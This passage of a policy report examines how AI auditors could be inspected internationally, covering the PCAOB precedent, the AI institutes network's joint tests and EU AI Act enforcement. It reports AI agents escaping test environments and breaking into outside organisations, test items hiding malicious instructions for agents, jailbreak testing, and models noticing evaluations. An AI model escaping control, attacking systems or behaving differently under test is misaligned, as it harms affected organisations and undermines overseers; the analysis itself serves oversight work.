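The PCAOB can find that an audit lacked sufficient evidence because detailed standards describe what an auditor should gather. AI auditing has few such standards. An inspector could confirm that an AI auditor ran 1,000 tests and kept the results, but might have no agreed basis for saying it should have run different ones. Manheim and colleagues argue that publishing more standards would make this worse, because standards multiply, contradict each other and go out of date. They propose a permanent board to keep auditing methods current. The PCAOB both writes and enforces audit standards, and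 an AI body would probably have to do the same.

Qualified people are also scarce. The PCAOB could deregister 97 firms because well over a thousand others remained. OpenAI has agreements with four independent assessors, so banning one would leave it with three. Inspectors of AI auditors would have to come from the same small community as the auditors and the developers' safety teams. Waiting periods between jobs reduce the resulting conflicts of interest, but they also keep some of the few qualified people from doing needed work.

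Inspections can be compromised when staff move between the regulator and the audit firms. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought along a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. Others later leaked more lists, and KPMG staff went back over the papers for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An inspector of AI audits could prevent this kind of leak by rechecking every audit, because there are only a handful of AI developers to cover.

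The board's troubles in Washington show the risk of depending on one government. An AI inspector in the same position could lose its staff or its independence after an election, and foreign governments that relied on its findings would have no say in the change. The risk would be smaller if several governments appointed the inspector's governing board and shared the cost.

### Which markets could serve as leverage

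Threatening to delist companies from American stock exchanges would put little pressure on Chinese AI developers. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, but also in Hong Kong. The threat would not affect DeepSeek, which is privately owned, or Zhipu and MiniMax, which are listed in Hong Kong.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments require an audit before buying an AI system, especially for health care or defence, and specify which AI risks ordinary insurance covers, so that developers would have to satisfy an insurer. Both measures would work best on companies that already sell to those governments. Chinese developers sell little to Western governments, so pressure on them would have to come from a larger market, such as a bloc of countries that refused to let banks and hospitals use unaudited models.

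The delisting threat succeeded partly because the demand was narrow. The United States asked to check the auditors of companies that wanted American investors' money. A country could similarly require anyone who sells an AI model to its hospitals to let it check the model's auditor. That would be reasonable, but it would cover only products on sale. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a foreign government could not have threatened to keep it off the market.

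### Would a state open its files on frontier models?

American inspectors in Hong Kong read the auditors' papers and did not examine the Chinese companies themselves, so they had no direct access to the companies' secrets. AI audits could use the same arrangement. A Chinese firm would audit a Chinese developer, and foreign inspectors would read the firm's test designs, transcripts and interview notes without access to the model's weights.

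Inspecting AI auditors would be harder than inspecting financial auditors, however. A financial auditor's papers about last year's sales mostly lose their value with time, and a rival cannot use them to copy the business. An AI auditor's papers might include training logs or a description of how a model breaks into computers. Inspectors would also want to keep copies, as the PCAOB does, and a government that saw its best models as military assets would be very unlikely to agree.

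China could avoid opening its most sensitive files if the companies concerned left American stock exchanges. Two weeks before it signed the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The board still inspected audits of other large state-owned companies. A government under similar pressure over AI could let foreigners check the auditors of its consumer chatbots but keep its strongest models at home, outside the inspections.

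In July 2026, members of a US congressional commission visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou but failed to get meetings with some leading technology companies, according to *The Uninvited Inspectors* (Wang, 2026). This is weak evidence of how Chinese AI companies might receive American inspectors, because the commission had recently urged tighter export controls against China and had nothing to offer in return.

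The United States would also have to decide whether to let foreign inspectors examine the audits of its own AI developers. According to China's summary of the 2022 agreement, each side could inspect audit firms in the other's territory. The United States gave up almost nothing by agreeing to this, since hardly any American companies list their shares in mainland China. But American AI models have users and effects all over the world, so an equal right of inspection would let Chinese officials read the papers of the firms that audit OpenAI and Anthropic. Congress would probably resist that at least as strongly as China resisted PCAOB inspections.

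### One country's inspector

The PCAOB protects investors in American markets, so even after China gave it access to audit files, it could not inspect audits of the property developer Evergrande, whose shares traded in Hong Kong. When Evergrande collapsed, Chinese regulators found that its main subsidiary, audited by PwC, had overstated revenue by about $78 billion over two years, roughly 260 times Luckin's invented sales.

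Other countries benefit from the board's work because it publishes inspection reports and penalties. But they cannot choose which firms it visits or read the unredacted papers, and most could never have forced China to open its files. An AI inspector with only American backing would likewise set its priorities by American risks. It might look closely at how audits tested whether a model helps with cyberattacks on American banks, but never ask whether they covered the model's errors in Swahili.

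Other governments could copy the American method by negotiating with each country separately. If 20 countries all wanted the right to inspect one another's AI auditors, they would need 190 two-way agreements (20 × 19 / 2), and the countries with small markets would get the worst terms. A single treaty could give all 20 the same rights, but its members would have to agree in advance to keep violators out of their markets.

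## Joint testing by the network of government AI institutes

Nine countries and the European Union already test AI models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have learned much about how to run the same test in different places. But they have no joint power to make a company open its files, and they have never published a joint judgement on whether a company's model is safe enough.

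### Ten members and a new name

The United States set up the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Each takes part through a government body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and announces that Britain will coordinate the network. The British and American institutes had already removed the word from their names that year.

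The work changed little, because the joint exercises had been about testing methods from the start. Politics in Washington is probably the main reason for the new name. The American institute belongs to the standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the institute takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

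China is not a member, and the last of those aims makes an invitation unlikely. Chinese evaluators can still read the network's reports and download its main testing software. But China had no say in choosing the methods, so it has little reason to trust a result just because an evaluator followed them.

### One model, three sets of scores

For a pilot in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used public tests that were probably too easy for it, because they mainly wanted to learn whether three governments would get the same result. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these scores:

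| Team | School maths problems solved | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

In the maths test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When their scores differed, the teams exchanged code and transcripts. They traced the difference to the software that picked out the model's final answer and to limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's first result had put the model's error rate at 10.1% instead of 3.8%.

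The reading scores differed even more, although the teams had simply made different choices. The F1 score combines precision, the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "physicist Marie Curie of Paris". Its recall is 100%, but its precision is 40%, so its F1 score is 57%. A prompt that asks for short answers can therefore raise the score even if the model answers no more questions correctly. The American team had the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions.

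If a law had set the pass mark at 80, the same model would have passed in Washington and failed in London and Singapore. None of the three scores is the true one. An auditor should refine the prompt to find out what a determined user could get out of a model, but not to find out what ordinary users will see.

### Ten languages and a lenient grader

The pilot also found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. In February 2025 the network tested whether safeguards are also weaker in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

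Singapore led the exercise and ran the tests, and the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Human graders judged whether each response was relevant and avoided helping with harm.

On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results were slightly worse in most languages than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models responded acceptably only about half the time.

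The pattern reversed for privacy, where English scored about 8% below the highest-scoring other language for one model and about 14% below it for the other. An auditor therefore can't estimate a model's scores in other languages by testing it in English and subtracting a fixed margin.

An AI model also graded every response, and it disagreed with the human graders in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was between 6 and 9% in Farsi, French and Korean, and no higher than 5% in the other four languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the response opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the AI grader accepted it. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model mentioned legal and ethical issues but also explained what the sample would need. The AI grader passed this response, while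 the human grader failed it.

Grading errors of this size could hide the problem the exercise was meant to find. If the AI grader was too lenient in every disputed Japanese case, relying on it alone would make the Japanese safeguards look almost 19 points better than they were, enough to conceal a real gap of 10 to 15 points between Japanese and English.

The human grades also had flaws. Most languages had few graders, and the results come from a single run. Canada's institute translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some of the prompts no longer tested for misuse.

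### Agents, fraud and hacking

The network published a third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Singapore tested two unnamed models for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each agent got 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. Others hid a malicious instruction in material the agent would read while doing a harmless job. The rest were innocent requests that an agent could easily handle badly, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

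The larger model passed 46% of its tasks on average and the smaller one 23%, much lower rates than in the earlier tests of conversation. The pass rate doesn't measure safety alone, because an agent could fail by doing something harmful, by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use the tools. In English, the agent was unable to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A more capable agent might pass more tasks overall but do more damage when it failed.

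The samples were also small. For a model that passes 46% of 156 tasks, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.078,

or about 8 percentage points either way. Many of the differences between languages could therefore be due to chance.

Grading was harder than in the language exercise. The two AI graders disagreed with humans on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A few agents noticed that their environment was simulated. One invented a false identity for a social security application, as instructed, and advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

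Britain led a separate set of hacking tests, which UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarises. British, Australian and EU staff gave two downloadable models the same exercises and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes, though stronger models might benefit more. One model became less accurate when its output was more random, while the other hardly changed. The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their ability. An auditor would have to repeat these checks for each new model.

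In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no later joint exercise published by October 2026. The network's newest joint results therefore cover models from 2025 or earlier, which were much less capable than the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### What the members agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of consensus that the members published in February 2026. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, and choose settings that suit that purpose. Evaluators should also check their results for faults, estimate the uncertainty, and consider other languages and cultures. Their reports should describe each test separately, give enough detail for others to repeat it, and state the main findings in terms non-specialists can understand.

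The members left five questions open:

- Should every test rest on a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators with little time or money do first?
- Which methods and results are too dangerous to share?
- How flexible should a standard report template be?
- How should evaluators test a whole AI system, including the software around the model?

Three members have since offered answers, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute advises evaluators to first ask which decision the results could change and to start with light tests. Canada's institute favours openness but would withhold details such as hacking datasets and successful jailbreaks. Singapore's institute describes how to test a complete system under realistic conditions.

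In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which turns some lessons of the exercises into instructions. For example, an evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports the best score will probably overrate the model, because some of the improvement is luck. The guidance therefore recommends refining prompts on one set of questions, typically 70 to 80% of the total, and reporting the score on questions the evaluator has not used before.

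Evaluators should keep complete logs and record the model version, the settings and the company hosting the model, since the same model can perform differently on different hosts. They should check AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample and report any sign that the model recognised it was being tested.

With those records, a second country could repeat a test instead of designing its own, and could find out why its score differed, as the three teams did in the pilot. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, the testing programs used in the pilot, include many public tests, so a new institute need not write everything itself. Common reporting rules would also make it harder for a developer to publish one flattering score without explaining how it got that result.

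But the guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade, and mostly tests of ability. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and how likely a model is to misbehave. It came out in the same month as the attack by OpenAI's agents, and would have been little help in investigating it. UK AISI says the members will work on testing agents next.

### What the network cannot do

The network gives its members no right to examine a company. Anyone could download most of the models in the joint exercises. Some members get more access on their own, as when UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, but this doesn't give the other nine members a right to do the same. The exercises included nothing like METR's reading of OpenAI's internal transcripts.

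There is no pass mark either. The July guidance explicitly leaves out how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every step and still not know whether a rate of 74% acceptable responses is good enough.

The members also do not publish verdicts on companies. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the language exercise but do not say which model got which score. Their results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, which would matter to a Kenyan hospital choosing between them. For the agent exercise, the network withheld the models' names. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that the main aim was improving testing, "not ranking models". Models cannot fail these exercises, so a poor result has no consequences.

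The members also have unequal roles. Adan and colleagues reviewed the three exercises and found that the institutes that led them also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the grading instructions. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

Lack of money doesn't fully explain this, because the same is true of Canada, and both countries may have preferred to specialise. Still, Kenya may not have been able to repeat the tests it helped to design. Kiswahili was also among the languages in which the AI graders were least reliable, and the Kenyan staff best placed to notice their errors had little control over them.

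### Do the institutes ignore systems already in use?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that the institutes were built to study frontier models and cannot examine the systems that already affect people's lives. They say the institutes' mandates do not include monitoring systems after release or measuring their effects on the people they score. They add that an average institute, with about $10 million and a few dozen staff, could hardly take on hundreds of public algorithms as well.

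The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes its AI institute's job as improving the security of AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards. The description does not mention welfare or child protection software.

According to Adan and colleagues, the Kenyan institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate to assess AI systems deployed in African contexts, but it does not appear to have its own computers for this work. In Kenya, at least, the obstacle is a lack of equipment more than a lack of legal mandate.

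Singapore is a partial exception. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a challenge run by IMDA, a Singaporean government agency. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to make language models produce stereotypes in regional languages, and succeeded more than 1,000 times. The challenge tested the fairness of what models write when people provoke them, but did not examine what happens to a family after a ministry's software gives the family a high score.

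Galdon Clavell and Magaard also treat the International AI Safety Report as the network's first report, although a separate group of experts wrote it. Their claim about every institute's mandate is therefore too broad, and some of their evidence is mistaken. But they are right about the joint work, because none of the three exercises examined a system that a public body was using or measured its effects on people.

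### The case for working only on methods

A network can be useful without powers, and not having them may be one reason its members cooperate so openly. In the pilot, Singapore let two other governments inspect its code and then corrected its score by more than six points. If a company's licence had depended on the first score, Singapore would have had a reason to defend that score, and the company's lawyers would have examined every later change. Testing downloadable models also let the teams share everything without exposing anyone's secrets.

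AI auditing, like financial auditing, also needs agreed methods before enforcement. If governments had set a pass mark in 2024, whether a model passed would have depended on which prompts the testers used.

If the network had powers, it might also lose the United States, its most important member. The United States takes part partly to advance its own interests, and would be unlikely to stay if nine other members could judge American companies. Even without powers, the network has some influence on developers, since the Frontier Model Forum's advice on testing in several languages draws on the network's work.

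Nobody has to use the network's methods, and its members have been slow to produce them. The first guidance took 20 months and still left out agents. A developer under commercial pressure can ignore it, or follow it and publish only the tests that went well. Governments could fix much of this without giving the network new powers, by writing its methods into their own laws and requiring developers to publish the results. Each government would then have to decide what counts as a failure, and have enough power over the developer to act on one.

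## The European Union's power to examine AI companies

The European Union belongs to the network of AI institutes, but unlike the network, it can make a company hand over a model for examination, order changes and impose a fine. These powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that binds all 27 member states. As Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act also applies to companies based elsewhere that put a general-purpose model on the EU market.

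The Act sets up two main kinds of supervision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the makers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a benefit.

### What the Commission can demand from a frontier developer

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk.

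Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, lists the Commission's powers by article:

1. Documents (Article 91). The Commission can demand technical documentation and other information.
2. Evaluation (Article 92). It can examine the model itself if the documents do not settle whether the company complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.
3. Corrective action (Article 93). It can order the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
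4. Fines (Article 101). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for evaluations. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the examiners do. Otherwise, a developer could learn which tests the examiners use and prepare its next model for them.

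METR had much less access when it investigated OpenAI's agents. The regulation entitles the Commission to nearly as much access to a model as AAL-3 requires, but it does not mention private interviews with staff or unannounced visits. The Commission must also specify the access it wants in a formal decision, so the company knows roughly what the examiners will look at.

If the danger is urgent and the Commission has preliminary evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening a case. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can read most of the file. If the Commission imposes the fine, the company can challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice.

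The Commission has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The American audit inspectors sent a team of about that size to Hong Kong for nine weeks to read the files of eight audits.

The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. Many of the best-qualified evaluators have worked with a developer recently because developers control access to the models. The Commission will have few experts to choose from if it applies the rule strictly, but a looser approach may let experts examine a past or future client.

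### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act does not specify in detail how a developer should test or protect a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides some of this detail. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

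Under that chapter, qualified outside evaluators should test a model for systemic risks in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also do so if it searched early enough for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a company that doesn't want an outside evaluator has little reason to search hard for one.

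Each company names the attackers its security must be able to resist. The list must include insiders and non-state hackers from outside the company, so the minimum is close to SL3 on RAND's five-level security scale. The code also treats the model itself as a possible insider that might copy its own weights or sabotage the company's systems.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory should send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach four weeks after its security team documented it.

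### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked some leading developers how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

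On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

The incidents were the attack on Hugging Face and a similar case at Anthropic, whose Claude model reached the internet during testing and broke into three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports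 that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. It had not announced an evaluation, an order or a fine under these powers.

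An investigation would first have to determine whether the Act's exemption for research applies. The Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research before release, according to passages quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024). Since both companies' agents escaped during tests, some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

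The Commission probably has a stronger case with some of OpenAI's agents than with others. A few of the agents involved in the July attack were copies of a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a company's duty to manage a public model's risks should presumably still apply when it runs the model in an exercise. But if the exemption covers the unreleased research model, which did most of the damage, the EU could not use its strongest powers on that model.

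The duty to report incidents is also unclear. Companies must report "serious" incidents without undue delay, but the Act leaves room for argument about how bad an incident must be. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

### High-risk systems: when a company may check itself

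Fairness comes mostly under the Act's second track. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because it serves a listed purpose, such as hiring, marking exams, scoring credit, awarding public benefits or policing.

Before selling such a system, the provider must check it against the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment, and declare that it complies. For nearly every purpose on the list, the provider does this assessment itself. The main exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition, where the provider may do the assessment only if it has fully followed recognised European standards or specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved for the task, must examine the provider's quality management and technical documents.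 AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual procedure, so notified bodies will check many AI medical devices.

The Act leaves the assessment of hiring, grading and welfare systems to their providers. Verma and colleagues overstate the amount of outside checking by giving the impression that notified bodies will examine these systems before use. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) warned about self-assessment in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, their study of the original proposal. They wanted stronger safeguards where companies check themselves, and verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts.

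The provider must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take suitable steps to correct them. Its instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The Act sets no maximum gap in performance between groups. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The change should help auditors who need sensitive data to compare groups, though it does not require anyone to collect such data.

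Public bodies and some private users must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, and send the results to a national authority. Uuk reports that the Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026.

If an EU country used the Latin American child-welfare system, it would probably count as high-risk because it helps direct public services. Its developer would have to look for gaps in the training data, and might notice that migrant children were missing from it. The ministry would have to consider which families the system could harm. But EU law would not require an outsider to recalculate the error rates before caseworkers received their first list. A national authority could demand the documents or test the system later, if it had the staff and a reason to investigate.

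### The timetable after the omnibus

The omnibus delayed most of the second track because the European standards that companies were supposed to follow were late and businesses had asked for more time. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new dates in its summary *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, as does Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
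|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, including on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk purposes such as hiring and benefits (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

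The EU can already examine frontier models, but hiring software will not come under the AI Act's high-risk rules until late 2027. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly.

National governments are not ready either. Gao cites a European Parliament briefing which found that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for supervision.

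### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The AI Act does not require a yearly outside audit of AI developers, but the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires one for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the systemic risks of their services every year and pay an independent organisation to audit their compliance. The auditors can demand data, enter premises and question staff. Their fee may not depend on the result, and they may not have sold related services to the company in the previous year.

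The first reports appeared in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. The consultancy FTI audited X, while Holistic AI, which specialises in testing algorithms, audited Wikipedia.

A platform that fails a single duty receives a negative overall opinion, so many of the first reports ended with one even though the auditors had accepted most of what the platform did. Many of the faults were procedural, such as gaps in a platform's archive of advertisements or poor explanations to users whose posts it had removed.

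Discrimination is one of the systemic risks in the DSA, along with illegal content, threats to elections and harm to children. For these risks, auditors mostly checked the platform's own assessment. They looked at whether the platform had considered the risk, whom it had consulted and what it had done in response. They seldom measured whether a recommendation algorithm treated one group worse than another. The DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures but sets no criteria for judging them, so auditors sometimes relied on the platform's interpretation.

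In March 2025 a coalition of civil society groups criticised the platforms' first risk assessments. It said the assessments concentrated on what users post, paid too little attention to risks from the platforms' own design, and gave outsiders too little data to tell whether the countermeasures worked. An auditor who mainly checks that an assessment exists and followed a reasonable process will not correct these weaknesses.

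Another concern is that platforms pay their auditors. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (*Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, 2024) cite scholars who fear "audit capture", in which a platform uses its market power to influence its auditors. Hartmann and colleagues count any auditor under contract to the developer as a second party, so by their definition the DSA's independent audits are not third-party audits.

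The Commission's own investigations have had more visible consequences than the DSA audits. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for using misleading verification badges, keeping a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers, in a case it had opened two years earlier, before any audit report existed. The audits still have some value because they force platforms to keep records and publish a response to each recommendation. But their results so far suggest that a yearly audit of AI developers would need much more specific standards than the DSA provided.

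### The argument for letting civil society in

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the EU has left researchers, journalists and campaign groups out of its audit system. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers apply for a platform's internal data, but the AI Act gives outsiders no comparable right to examine a model or its data. Hartmann and colleagues want such access at least for high-risk systems. They point to Rotterdam, where software for detecting welfare fraud was biased against immigrants.

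Outsiders can find evidence of discrimination, as a Dutch case about job advertisements shows. Global Witness, a campaign group, bought job advertisements on Facebook and recorded who saw them. Facebook showed receptionist jobs overwhelmingly to women and mechanic jobs overwhelmingly to men. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued a non-binding ruling that this was sex discrimination. Global Witness needed only an advertiser's account and a modest budget. Outsiders cannot test a ministry's benefits software this way, because only officials can use it.

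Outsiders have some role under the AI Act. Anyone can complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach within its remit, and people who work with AI providers can report one confidentially. National equality bodies can obtain documents about high-risk systems and ask for a test. In November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum elected a co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-liberties group. But people have to suspect a problem before they can complain, and families with a high risk score may not know that the score exists.

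There are good reasons to limit access. A group that obtained a frontier model's weights could leak them, or fail to protect them from a foreign intelligence service. A rival company could set up or fund a research group to learn trade secrets. Detailed records about children or patients are private whatever the researcher's motives. Small developers might struggle to answer many separate requests. Some campaigners will decide what they expect to find before they start.

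These objections are strongest for frontier models and much weaker for most questions about fairness, because answering them seldom requires access to a model's weights. To protect personal records, a statistics office could compare error rates on its own computers and release only the totals. The DSA's approval system could be a starting point, since applicants must disclose their funding, show that they are independent of commercial interests and protect the data. It would have to admit applicants from outside universities, because campaign groups and journalists have uncovered several of the best-known cases of bias.

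Outside pressure could also help the Commission. Uuk describes an open letter in which researchers and campaign groups complained that the strictest duties for frontier models depend on what companies declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company used.

### Could a wider group of countries copy it?

The EU is the closest existing example of an international auditor for AI. One law covers safety, security and fairness, and the Commission can examine a company without first asking its home government. A certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme such as the EUCC can also count towards meeting the security requirements for a high-risk system.

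The system depends on institutions that most groups of countries do not share. The first is a market of about 450 million people, which most developers would be reluctant to lose. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) cites the treaty article on the internal market as the legal basis for the omnibus. A wider body without a common market would have to persuade each member separately to block a model, and some would be tempted to allow it.

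The European Union also has a court whose judgments bind both companies and governments. If OpenAI disputes the meaning of the research exemption, the Court of Justice can settle its meaning for all 27 countries. Under a treaty without such a court, each government might interpret the exemption differently.

The third is a legislature. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and it became law the following July. Changing a treaty usually takes much longer, because each country has to ratify the change. But a legislature can weaken rules as quickly as it strengthens them, and the omnibus postponed protections against discrimination.

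Even the EU leaves military AI and national security to its members. The AI Act covers neither, and nor does the Council of Europe's convention. The Act also relies on national authorities to oversee most high-risk systems, and many of these authorities are behind schedule. An international body with more members would probably find it easiest to divide the work in the same way, with a central team for the few frontier developers and national authorities for the many systems that score people, but the fairness of its audits would then vary with each country's budget.

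Countries outside the EU could also benefit from its powers. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Australia or Kenya could negotiate such an agreement and ask what the AI Office had learned about a model in use there. They could not tell the AI Office which models to examine, and the Commission might withhold a company's most sensitive secrets. But with only a confidentiality agreement, a small country would probably get better evidence than it could obtain from the developer.

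## The 2026 negotiations over an international AI institution

The European Commission can examine an AI company because it is backed by a law, a court and a large market. No wider group of countries has all three, but in 2026 many governments began debating whether to create an international AI institution. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's main week in September, compared with three in 2017. Between July and November, different groups of states produced one treaty and several declarations. The treaty's published functions do not include auditing, and the declarations that call for independent evaluation are not binding.

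### July: the World AI Cooperation Organization

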